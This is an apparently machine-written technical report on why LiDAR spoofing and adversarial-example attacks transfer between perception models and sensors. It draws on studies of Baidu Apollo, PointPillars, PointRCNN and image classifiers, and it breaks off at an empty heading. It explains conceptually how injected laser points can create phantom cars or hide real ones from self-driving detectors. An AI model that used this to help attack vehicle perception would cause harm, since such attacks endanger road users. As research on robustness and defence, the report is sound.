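# Why attacks built on inputs unseen in training transfer between perception models and sensors

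## The claim, and what it means for an attack to transfer

A perception model is a learned system that turns sensor data into labels or object positions. Self-driving cars run such models on camera images and on data from LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. In a spoofing attack, someone feeds the sensor a false signal, which the sensor records as a real measurement. Injection attacks add points to create a false object, and removal attacks delete the points of a real one. An attack transfers if it also works on a model or sensor other than the one on which it was prepared. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) notes that very few makers of autonomous vehicles release their perception software. Transfer therefore matters in practice, because an outside attacker would usually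 have to prepare an attack on one model and hope it has the same effect on another.

A few dozen false laser points can be enough to make a driving system report a car that is not there. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) did this to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, in about 75% of attempts with 60 points. They tested only this system, using a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's parameters; a black-box attack does not. They still reasoned that, because nobody had foreseen spoofed points when training such models, "other models are also likely to be vulnerable to such spoofing patterns". This inference is plausible but stated too loosely to test.

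### From laser pulses and pixels to labelled objects

A LiDAR fires pulses at many fixed vertical and horizontal angles and calculates distance from the time each echo takes to return. Each point in the resulting point cloud has three coordinates and the strength of the return. A pulse stops at the nearest solid surface, so a car behind a van shows up only in part. The beams spread out, so fewer of them hit a distant car than a near one. In KITTI, a public dataset of road recordings, an unobstructed car a few metres ahead has around 2,000 points; Sun and colleagues show a partly hidden one with 38.

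A camera records incoming light as a flat grid of pixels and doesn't measure distance. Camera-only systems therefore have to reconstruct the third dimension, for example by combining several images, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. The usual perception model for either sensor is a detector, which outputs boxes around objects, each with a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold.

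Engineers train a detector on recorded scenes in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its boxes match the human-drawn ones as closely as possible on average. The KITTI dataset supplies 7,481 point clouds, which Sun and colleagues divided into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for checking the result. A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from, with their relative frequencies. KITTI's distribution includes distant and half-hidden cars but not laser pulses from a spoofer.

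A point cloud is an irregular list, but standard image networks expect a regular grid, so the designer of a LiDAR detector must decide how to arrange the points. This decision is a large part of the detector's architecture, meaning the model's design rather than its training data. Apollo projects the cloud into a top-down view, divides it into 512 by 512 cells, and describes each cell with eight numbers, such as the greatest height and the count of points. VoxelNet divides space into small volumes and learns a summary of each, and PointPillars does the same with vertical columns. PointRCNN processes individual points, proposes boxes, and then refines them.

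The way a model represents its input can be enough to make it vulnerable. Apollo's view from above loses height information, and Cao and colleagues saw the system merge reflections from the road surface with their spoofed points. In one case, it detected a false obstacle made from 20 spoofed points as an object of 283 points. They list the loss of height information as one reason the attack worked. This weakness comes from Apollo's architecture, so a detector that keeps the height of its points need not share it, even if it was trained on the same recordings.

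The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, under a stated criterion. Sun and colleagues count a success when the detector reports a vehicle at the target location, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car, with a score above the default threshold. They divide the number of successes by the number of point clouds tested. Cao and colleagues accept any obstacle between 2 and 8 metres ahead. Changing the zone, threshold or object class would change the rate even if the attack and model stayed the same, so rates of 75% from one laboratory and 80% from another do not show which of two detectors is more vulnerable.

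### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training constrains a model's output only where the training distribution has data.
2. Models for the same task share the same gaps, because their data come from honest sensors and often from the same recordings.
3. In those gaps the models fall back on similar cues.
4. They therefore fail alike, and an attack that exploits a gap in one model will work on others.

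The first premise follows from what training minimises, namely the average error over the training distribution. An input that never occurs there adds nothing to the average. Two models can reach the same score and still give opposite answers on that input. *Predicting is not Understanding* makes the point as a matter of definition: the 2022 paper calls performance outside the training domain underspecified, since the objective uses only data from inside it. The usual check on held-out examples does not close the gap, because those examples come from the same distribution. (Training does influence a network's output elsewhere, since the same parameters process every input. It just does not settle what that output will be.)

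The second premise is nearly as safe for spoofing. Sun and colleagues tested PointPillars and PointRCNN models trained on the same 3,712 KITTI scenes, while Apollo's published model was trained on Baidu's own labelled data. The two datasets surely differ in streets, weather and traffic, but recordings of ordinary driving contain no spoofed pulses.

The argument depends on the third premise, which is its weak step. Training does not settle how a model responds to an input it never saw, so several models may respond differently even if they have the same gaps in their training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured this variation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Two copies gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary test pictures.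 They disagreed on 50.9% of pictures from ObjectNet, a collection that shows the same classes of object in unfamiliar settings and positions. In a second case, ten models for reading retinal scans, all with the same architecture and training data, received images from a type of camera absent from their training. Their accuracy varied more on that camera than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual frequency) on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

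The ObjectNet figures also give evidence that the copies share mistakes. Each copy was right on only 25.9% of those pictures, yet any two agreed on 49.1%. Two copies can both have been right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of the pictures. Chance explains little of that, because there were so many labels to choose from.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested sixteen image classifiers, all trained on the ImageNet photographs, on altered pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes, and found even more agreement. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures, more consistently than human observers did among themselves. The two most similar classifiers came from different families, one with 121 layers and one with 18. The paper measured only whether two models were right or wrong together, whereas D'Amour and colleagues also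 counted two different wrong labels as disagreement, so the results conflict less than they appear to. The coarser measure is more relevant to an injection attack, where what matters is whether each detector reports the false car. However, the paper tested altered pictures rather than spoofed signals, and the shared training set may explain part of the similarity.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism that could lead different models to give similar outputs on unfamiliar inputs. As inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's output often drifts towards a constant, close to the best answer it could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training data, so two models trained with the same labels would drift towards the same output. The pattern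 held across eight datasets and several architectures, with exceptions that include adversarial inputs, which are crafted to cause errors.

This mechanism probably does not help an attacker who injects points. Most of the space around a vehicle is empty, so a detector that has to guess without evidence should guess that a given spot is empty. Kang and colleagues did not study detectors, but if detectors behave like the networks in that study, they would tend not to report objects at unfamiliar points. To produce a false car, an attacker instead needs the models to share a positive cue for "car" that the injected points happen to satisfy.

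### Four relations between an attack and the training data

"Unseen in training" covers several situations, and the reason why models might fail together is different in each.

An unfamiliar input resembles nothing in the training data. Cao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns of 160 spoofed points each, and Apollo reported no obstacle for any of them, so novelty alone was not enough to cause a false detection. Sun and colleagues later inserted points from uncontrolled spoofing into the input of three detectors, and a newer version of Apollo reported false cars far more often than PointPillars or PointRCNN did. Several models might still fail together on such inputs if they share a fallback, or if their representations reduce odd data to the same familiar form. But this relation gives the least reason of the four to expect shared failures.

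In an impossible combination, every part occurs in training, but the arrangement breaks a physical rule. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved them, in software, to a spot just ahead of the vehicle with nothing in between. A real car there would return many more points, yet all three detectors reported a car in every case, with scores close to the original ones. In unaltered recordings, a car-shaped fragment is always a car, and the object hiding the rest of it is always present, so learning to check for that object does little to improve a model's performance in training. Sun and colleagues add a reason from architecture, which is that convolutions respond most strongly to patterns in a small neighbourhood, while the hidden car and the object in front of it stand apart in space. In terms of the third premise, the detectors share a reliance on the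 fragment's shape and a lack of training examples in which that shape is not a car.

A replayed object produces a false signal so close to a real object's that it resembles the model's training data. If the signal copies a car, any accurate detector should report a car. The models fail together because they are accurate, so a replay that deceives ten detectors is no evidence that gaps in training data make attacks transfer. The difference between replayed objects and impossible combinations is a matter of degree. Sun and colleagues' equipment could place at most 200 points, a tenth of what a nearby car returns, so their attack counts as an impossible combination.

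A removal attack erases the evidence of a real object from the sensor data. If the remaining point cloud is identical to that of an empty road, every model must give the output it gives for an empty road, whatever its architecture or training, because its input contains no information about the object. If the erasure is only partial, a few points may survive, or a patch without returns may remain where the object blocked the beams. Whether a detector uses these traces depends on what it learned, so the argument from gaps applies again.

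### Single inputs and types of attack

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines transferability as the ability of an input made to fool one model to fool others as well. In this single-input transfer, the attacker prepares the input on a source model and tries it on a target model. Attack-type transfer is a weaker relation, in which one kind of attack fools many models, though not necessarily with the same inputs.

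A type of attack can transfer between models even if the individual inputs do not. Sun and colleagues optimised 20 sets of false points against Apollo, and none of them deceived PointPillars or PointRCNN. Sparse car shapes, which they made without reference to any model, succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors once they had over 60 points. The attack type therefore transferred, but we can't tell from success rates alone whether the same shapes fooled all three detectors.

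Suppose 80 out of 100 spoofed inputs fool detector A, and 80 of the same 100 fool detector B. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the expected number that fool both is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64. A count of 78 would suggest that the errors are related.

| Inputs that fool | Unrelated errors | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| both detectors | 64 | 78 |
| A only | 16 | 2 |
| B only | 16 | 2 |
| neither | 4 | 18 |

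The success rates are identical in the two columns. Chance alone would give about 64, and the result would fall between 61 and 67 in about 39 cases out of 40, so 78 is far outside the range expected by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number, error consistency, written κ (kappa). They take the share of inputs on which two models have the same outcome, both right or both wrong, and compare it with the share expected from unrelated errors:

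κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, the expected share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The 78 joint failures and 18 joint successes give an observed share of 0.96, so κ is (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875. κ is zero when the errors are unrelated and one when the outcomes are identical. The pair of classifiers with 121 and 18 layers had a κ of 0.793. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for models of equal accuracy, as the share of outcomes that one model would have to copy from the other if it produced the rest independently. Under this interpretation, a κ of 0.875 means that B behaves as if it copied A's outcome on seven out of eight inputs.

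*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) presents κ as a measure of which items a model fails, with the effect of accuracy removed. Klein and colleagues show that some of that effect remains. If one model fails on every input, κ is zero whatever the other model does, and if the two models' accuracies differ widely, κ cannot be high. When an attack always succeeds on A, κ therefore cannot show whether A and B have the same weak points. Estimates of κ are also noisy. With 400 inputs and a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, and tests on physical sensors may well use fewer inputs.

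More commonly, researchers keep only the inputs that fool the source model and report how many of them also fool the target. In the example with unrelated errors, 64 of the 80 inputs that fool A also fool B, which gives a "transfer rate" of 80%. But B fails on 80% of the whole set, so inputs that fool A are no more likely than the rest to fool B. A transfer rate is informative only when compared with the target's failure rate on similar inputs that were not selected or optimised using the source model.

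Two detectors can also appear to share a weakness because some inputs are stronger than others. Suppose half of the 100 inputs contain many false points and always succeed, while the other half contain few and succeed 60% of the time on each detector, independently. Each detector again fails on 80 inputs on average. The expected number of joint failures is now 50 + 18, or 68, because both detectors fail on all the dense inputs. Testing whether they share a more specific weakness requires comparing inputs of equal strength.

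### Between models, between sensors

So far, the point cloud has stayed fixed while the model changed. Wiyatno and colleagues subdivide this transfer between models by target, which may be another network trained on the same data or on a different part of it, a model that uses another learning technique, or a model for another task. The main tests by Sun and colleagues also belong here, since they used software to insert their false points into recorded clouds.

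Transfer between units of one sensor type means that the same false signal produces the same false points in another LiDAR. The four premises don't cover this, because a sensor accepts or rejects a pulse according to its optics, electronics and timing, none of which are learned from road scenes. Cao and colleagues spoofed a 16-beam unit and inferred from the similar design that a 64-beam unit would also be vulnerable. They also noted that a LiDAR with unpredictable pulses would lack the regularity that spoofing depends on. The attack's overall success rate is the share of attempts in which the false points arrive intact, multiplied by the share of those that the detector misreads. If these are 50% and 80%, the attack succeeds 40% of the time, but a test of the detector alone would give 80%.

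Even the signal does not carry over between sensor types, such as from LiDAR to camera, because the delay that fakes a distance in a LiDAR has no counterpart in a grid of pixels. The general strategy of looking for something that genuine recordings never contain might transfer, which would be the most abstract form of attack-type transfer. Vehicles often carry both sensors and combine their data, which engineers call sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which joins the raw or lightly processed data before detection, from late fusion, which matches finished boxes from separate detectors by their overlap. In a vehicle with both sensors, a false car made only of laser points has no match in the camera image, so the outcome depends on the system's rule for resolving the disagreement.

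## What theory predicts about inputs outside the training data

The argument depends on its third premise, that models rely on similar cues for inputs outside their training data. Most theory on why attacks transfer covers ordinary pictures altered so slightly that a person would still label them correctly. Less theory covers inputs far from all training data. A false car made of 60 laser points falls between these cases because it changes the scene more than slightly, but its shape partly resembles the training data.

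### Small changes to a familiar input

A model's loss measures how far its output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and its length, or norm, is the rate of that increase. An attacker with access only to the source model can calculate its gradient but not the target's.

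Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much damage such an attacker can do to the target. Write ĝ for the source's gradient and g for the target's, and let the attacker move the input by a distance ε. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately the inner product of the step and the gradient. The step that raises the source's loss most therefore runs along ĝ:

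step = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

The same step raises the target's loss by

step · g = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

If ε = 0.5, the target's gradient has a norm of 4 and the cosine between the source and target gradients is 0.25, the target's loss rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. An attack prepared directly on the target has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by 2.0, so the increase from the transferred attack is a quarter as large. The norm of the source's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. Whether a rise of 0.5 changes the target's label depends on how close the input already was to being misclassified.

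A cosine of 0.25 is low but far above chance. For pictures with 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in many of these tests, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√784, or ±0.036. In the example, a random step would change the target's loss by only about 0.07 and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. An attack transfers in this setting only if something has made the two models sensitive to similar changes.

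The two factors in this formula, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's, are two of the paper's three metrics. The third, variability, is the variance of the source's loss at the attacked input when the source is retrained on fresh samples from the same distribution. High variability suggests that the attack exploits a quirk of one training run, which the target probably lacks. Gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In the tests, one logistic classifier had the largest gradients of any model but was not the most vulnerable.

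Demontis and colleagues tested transfer on pictures of handwritten eights and nines. They trained the target models on 5,900 pictures and the source models, on which they prepared the attacks, on 5,900 different ones. The learning algorithms ranged from linear classifiers to neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The simpler version of each algorithm had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Attacks prepared on simpler models also transferred better on average. Transferred attacks came closer to the effect of direct ones when the gradients of the source and target were better aligned. Since source and target shared no training pictures, drawing them from the same distribution was enough for attacks to transfer, even when the sources had only a fifth of the data.

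A model's robustness also depends on what the attacker can change. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, failed on the digits when an attack altered nearly every pixel a little. In one tree, any value above 0.002 in a certain pixel counted as evidence of an eight, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In the same paper, the forests were much more robust when detecting Android malware, where the attack could switch on only a few of 5,000 yes-or-no features. A LiDAR spoofer makes whole points appear or vanish, which resembles neither case.

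The derivation holds for small steps, or for longer steps if the model's loss is nearly linear over them. Injecting dozens of points does not clearly satisfy either condition. The derivation may still explain why none of the 20 sets of points that Sun and colleagues optimised against Apollo deceived PointPillars or PointRCNN. Apollo's gradient passes through a fixed set of eight numbers for each grid cell, whereas PointPillars learns its own summary of each column and PointRCNN processes individual points. The directions that raise Apollo's loss may therefore be poorly aligned with those that raise the other two models' losses. Confirming this would require measuring how closely the three detectors' gradients align.

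### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient is only the steepest of many harmful directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many there are and how many two models share. Suppose an attack needs only a fraction α of the rise in loss that a full step along the gradient would give. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each supply it, because the squared cosines of their angles with the gradient add up to at most one. If a fifth of the full rise is enough, there can be up to 25 such directions.

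On handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled one simple neural network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. The widely quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from this pair. The directions span a continuous region, and random steps within it fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, the type more common in image recognition, only 2 of 15 directions transferred. The overlap between models therefore depends heavily on architecture, even for a task this simple.

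Tramèr and colleagues also compared models' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes. For a logistic classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network, they measured how far they could move in a straight line from each test picture before the label changed. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the test picture. An alteration that crosses one boundary therefore needs to be only slightly larger to cross the other.

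One tested direction led towards random noise. Moving in that direction leads outside the training data, and the models still changed their labels at similar distances. This supports the third premise more directly than the slight alterations do, because it shows how models respond where they have no training data. However, the tasks were easy and the models were small. The measurement also stopped at the first change of label, so it does not show whether the models agree beyond that point.

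Training the target on adversarial examples, as a defence, only partly removed this closeness, raising the average distance between the two boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. The source's boundary lay 1.64 from the starting picture, so a step of about 2.3 in the attack direction would still cross both boundaries on average. The attack allowed steps of 5.

Some attacks need no source model. Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers that tell threes from sevens. They took the difference between the average image of a three and the average image of a seven, then shifted each image along that difference, towards the average of the other digit. A person could still read the shifted digits.

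| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They proved that the shift fools any model that meets two conditions. The model's final layer must rely on the difference between the class averages, and its earlier layers must roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, and it was the most resistant. Sun and colleagues' sparse car shapes, also made without reference to any model, resemble this attack. Both attacks add a kind of evidence for the wrong answer that any accurate model has had to learn.

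The paper then constructed a task on which attacks do not transfer. A linear and a quadratic classifier for threes and sevens originally shared over 60% of their adversarial examples. The researchers then allowed pixels to take negative values and changed two pixels at the centre of every picture, giving them the same sign in sevens and opposite signs in threes. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative by itself. The quadratic model multiplies pairs of pixels, so it can predict the label perfectly from the pattern. The usual small changes across the picture still easily fooled the linear model, and flipping the signs of the two pixels easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Both models had learned from the same pictures and missed the same range of inputs in training, but the attacks failed to transfer because the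 models relied on different cues.

### Predictive but fragile features

If common cues explain transfer, it should be possible to find them in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

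E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse its average agreement with the correct class. For example, if a feature's average agreement is 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every input, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature now points to the wrong class. Standard training selects features only for usefulness, so models learn both robust and non-robust ones.

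To test whether the fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each a new label at random. They altered each photograph very slightly until an existing classifier gave it the new label. A person might see a dog labelled "ship". New networks trained only on these altered photographs classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

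In a harsher version, the images in each class were all labeled as one other class, so the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Test accuracy was still 43.7%. A later analysis found that visible features had leaked a small amount of information into the random version, but in this version such leakage would have lowered the accuracy.

In the same experiment, five architectures were trained on the consistently mislabelled pictures, made with a network called ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also, after normal training, the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. With only five architectures the evidence is limited, but it fits the idea that attacks transfer between models that learn the same fragile features.

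This explanation conflicts with the argument from gaps. According to Ilyas and colleagues, slight alterations transfer because the training data contain a fragile cue that is useful to any model trained for the task. More clean data of the same kind would reinforce the cue rather than remove it. The transfer of slight alterations between image models, however common, is therefore poor evidence that shared gaps make attacks transfer. It is better evidence that models trained for the same task learn some of the same cues, including cues that people do not notice.

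Fragile features probably do not account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They cite alterations that another researcher designed not to transfer, and from which networks could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of model weights. There is no reason to expect a model with different weights to share them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that many fragile features are entangled with sturdy ones, so a small pattern with no apparent meaning may be part of a larger one that a person would recognise. Its experiments used this link to produce alterations that transfer well. The link would also explain why different models learn the same fragile patterns, since each has to learn the larger ones.

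Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* that the cause of adversarial examples is still an open question. Their survey lists incomplete training data among the proposed reasons why adversarial examples exist. It lists different reasons for transfer, namely that models learn similar features or boundaries and that the regions where they fail are large and overlap.

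### Confidence far from the data

Spoofed points can also form an input that resembles nothing in training. An ideal model would have low confidence in its prediction for such an input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, instead become highly confident as their inputs grow without limit.

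A ReLU is a simple unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, and because the regions are finite in number and convex, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score for each class k is

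score = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α. A classifier usually converts scores to confidences by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, so this margin drives its confidence towards 100%. With two classes whose slopes are 0.3 and 0.1 and whose constants are equal, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

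The proof shows that the network will be confident, but not which class it will predict. That depends on the slopes in the outermost region, where there were no training data. Two networks could each predict a different class for the same input with 99.9% confidence. A detector may also predict with high confidence that there is no object. Cao and colleagues' 100 random patterns produced no obstacle in Apollo, which is what one would expect if "no object" is the usual prediction.

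Pixel values and LiDAR range both have a maximum, so the theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit, does not apply directly to either. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on valid images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photographs, 82.5% on smoothed random noise and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 46.3% on noise and 82.1% on handwritten letters. Both networks were most confident on familiar inputs, but their confidence on unfamiliar ones was still well above 10%, the level justified for a guess among ten equally common classes.

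Kang and colleagues' observation that outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs does not contradict the theorem, because they measured networks on actual datasets, while the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit. The confidences above are consistent with a partial drift, which can leave a network far from a cautious guess. The digit network's reaction to letters suggests that a familiar element, such as pen strokes, helps to sustain its confidence.

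Behaviour far from the data also depends on architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, assigns nearly equal confidence to all classes when the input is far enough from all of them. A ReLU network trained on the same data can be nearly certain about the same input. Training can partly correct this overconfidence. When half of the training images were noise, on which the network was trained to favour no class, a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%. However, its confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection, hardly changed (76.4% before and 76.1% after).

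### Equally accurate models that diverge

The strongest theoretical objection to the argument is that models can respond differently to inputs missing from their training data. D'Amour and colleagues support this objection with models simple enough to analyse completely. Their 50 copies of one image classifier also often disagreed on unfamiliar pictures.

A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Data from those weeks determine this difference, but not β or D individually. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days fits the early data as well as a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the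 first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Their other example, which concerns attacks more directly, is a network with one hidden layer. The first set of weights is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. In the limit of many data points and many units, any two random draws of the first layer lead to the same error on the training distribution, but the two resulting models compute functions that differ almost as much as that error allows. For any such model, some small shift of the inputs triples its error but barely affects a model with a different draw. This attack therefore hardly transfers, even though the models have the same architecture, data and accuracy.

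The result seems to conflict with the shared directions that Tramèr and colleagues found, probably because the first layer of this network is never trained. Its features stay random, so nothing makes two models sensitive in the same directions. In ordinary networks, training shapes the features in every layer, and models trained on the same task can learn similar ones. If this explanation is right, the theoretical result describes models that share only a gap in their training data.

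In experiments with ordinary networks, the random starting point affected how copies of an image classifier handled unfamiliar damage, but nearly all the loss of accuracy was common to the copies. The 50 copies had almost identical accuracy on standard test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and copies that coped better with one kind of damage were not reliably better at another. Average accuracy fell from 75.9% on the standard pictures to 19.7% on the pixelated ones, a drop more than twenty times the 2.4-point standard deviation. Average accuracy does not show whether the copies failed on the same pictures.

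D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may fail in new conditions. In a structural failure, the model relies on a cue that improves accuracy on the training data but later misleads it. For example, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink improves accuracy on those pictures, so identically trained models should share the defect. In an underspecified failure, the training data do not determine how a model responds to the new conditions, so its response depends on arbitrary details such as its starting weights. A car-shaped spoof involves both, since relying on the car shape improves every detector's accuracy in training, but the training data do not determine how each detector responds to the physical violation.

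### A toy model of a spoofed car

The following toy model, made for this report and not taken from any paper, combines the two. A detector gives each spot on the road a score and reports a car if the score is above zero:

score = 6s − 3 + wv

Here s is 1 if the points at that spot have the shape of a car and 0 otherwise. The variable v is 1 if the scene breaks a physical rule, for example if a nearby car returns only a few points even though nothing in front hides the rest of it. In recordings made without an attack, v is always 0, so a real car scores 3 and an empty spot scores −3, whatever the value of w.

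Training adjusts w according to the gradient of the loss L with respect to w. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂score) × v

which is zero for every training example because v is zero. The parameter w therefore keeps the random value it had before training began. Suppose that this value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and that many engineers train such a detector independently. All the detectors are equally accurate on honest data, and all have the same gap.

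A car-shaped spoof (s = 1, v = 1) scores 3 + w, so it fools every model whose w is above −3. A shapeless spoof (s = 0, v = 1) scores −3 + w, so it fools only models whose w is above 3.

| Standard deviation of w | Models fooled by a car-shaped spoof | Models fooled by a shapeless spoof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 62% | 38% |

The gap is the same in both columns of the table, but the share of models fooled is very different. A false car fools most models only if they share a positive cue, here the car shape, as well as the gap. If the score consisted of wv alone, models would have the gap but no cue and no default, and each spoof would fool half of them. D'Amour and colleagues' objection succeeds as σ grows, because the part of the score that training left undetermined outweighs the part it determined, and both columns approach 50%.

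The share fooled by a car-shaped spoof depends on the ratio of the margin by which a real car clears the threshold (3 here) to σ. Increasing the margin makes the detector more certain about real cars but also more likely to accept a false one, so greater confidence on unspoofed data doesn't protect against this kind of spoof.

In the toy model, an attack type can also transfer even if the detectors' errors are unrelated. If there are many different physical violations, each with its own untrained weight, and σ is 3, each detector is fooled by about 84% of the car-shaped spoofs. Any two detectors are both fooled by 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%. This is the overlap expected by chance, so their error consistency κ is zero. High success rates on many detectors would then be evidence that they share a positive cue, but not that they respond to the violations in the same way.

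The toy model makes several simplifications that favour a clean result. It gives every detector the same values of 6 and −3, which builds in the shared cue. Real detectors have no separate parameter for physical violations. They process genuine and spoofed scenes with the same parameters, so training does influence the response to a violation, in a direction that the toy model cannot predict. Many engineers also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters the data do not support. It would push w towards zero, and then every car-shaped spoof would succeed and every shapeless one would fail. The toy model also assumes that a detector can register the violation, but an architecture that processes only small neighbourhoods might not.

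Removal attacks work differently because they need no positive cue. Suppose an attacker deletes most of a real car's points and leaves a patch without returns as the only trace. The car shape is gone, so s = 0, and the odd patch makes v = 1. The score is −3 + w, so the detector misses the car unless w is above 3. When the standard deviation of w is 1, 99.9% of models miss the car, and when it is 3, 84% do. These models fail together because they share a default of reporting nothing without evidence of an object.

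## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have tested transfer for longer on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, than on detectors. In some experiments, they optimise a slight change to an ordinary picture, so the input stays close to the training data. In others, the whole picture is unlike the training data, which is closer to the case in the argument from gaps.

### Slight changes optimised on one network

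Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported that such examples transfer. Using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training pictures, they looked for the smallest change to each picture that made a given network misread it, then showed the altered pictures to other networks. Alterations that always fooled a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. Random noise of a larger average size did not fool either network.

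Some of the other error rates in this experiment are not due to transfer. A simple linear classifier misread 23.8% of the pictures altered to fool the 200-unit network, but it misread 21.2% of the pictures even before they were altered.

To test whether transfer depends on the training images, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. The smallest alterations that fooled one network fooled the others only 5% to 26% of the time. The researchers then enlarged these alterations, which typically measured 0.06, to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

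| Source and target | In common | Target misreads |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | training pictures | 98% |
| B to A | training pictures | 96% |
| A to C | layer sizes | 43% |
| C to A | layer sizes | 27% |
| B to C | neither | 22% |
| C to B | neither | 50% |

Training on the same pictures raised the average error rate from about 35% to 97%. Among networks trained on different pictures, having the same layer sizes made almost no difference on average (35% with the same sizes, 36% without). Even pairs that shared neither training pictures nor layer sizes had error rates 8 and 18 times as high as those from random noise of the same size, which stayed under 3%. Three small networks are limited evidence for general conclusions, and both halves of MNIST come from the same distribution. But the result shows that transfer depends only partly on the particular training pictures.

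### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

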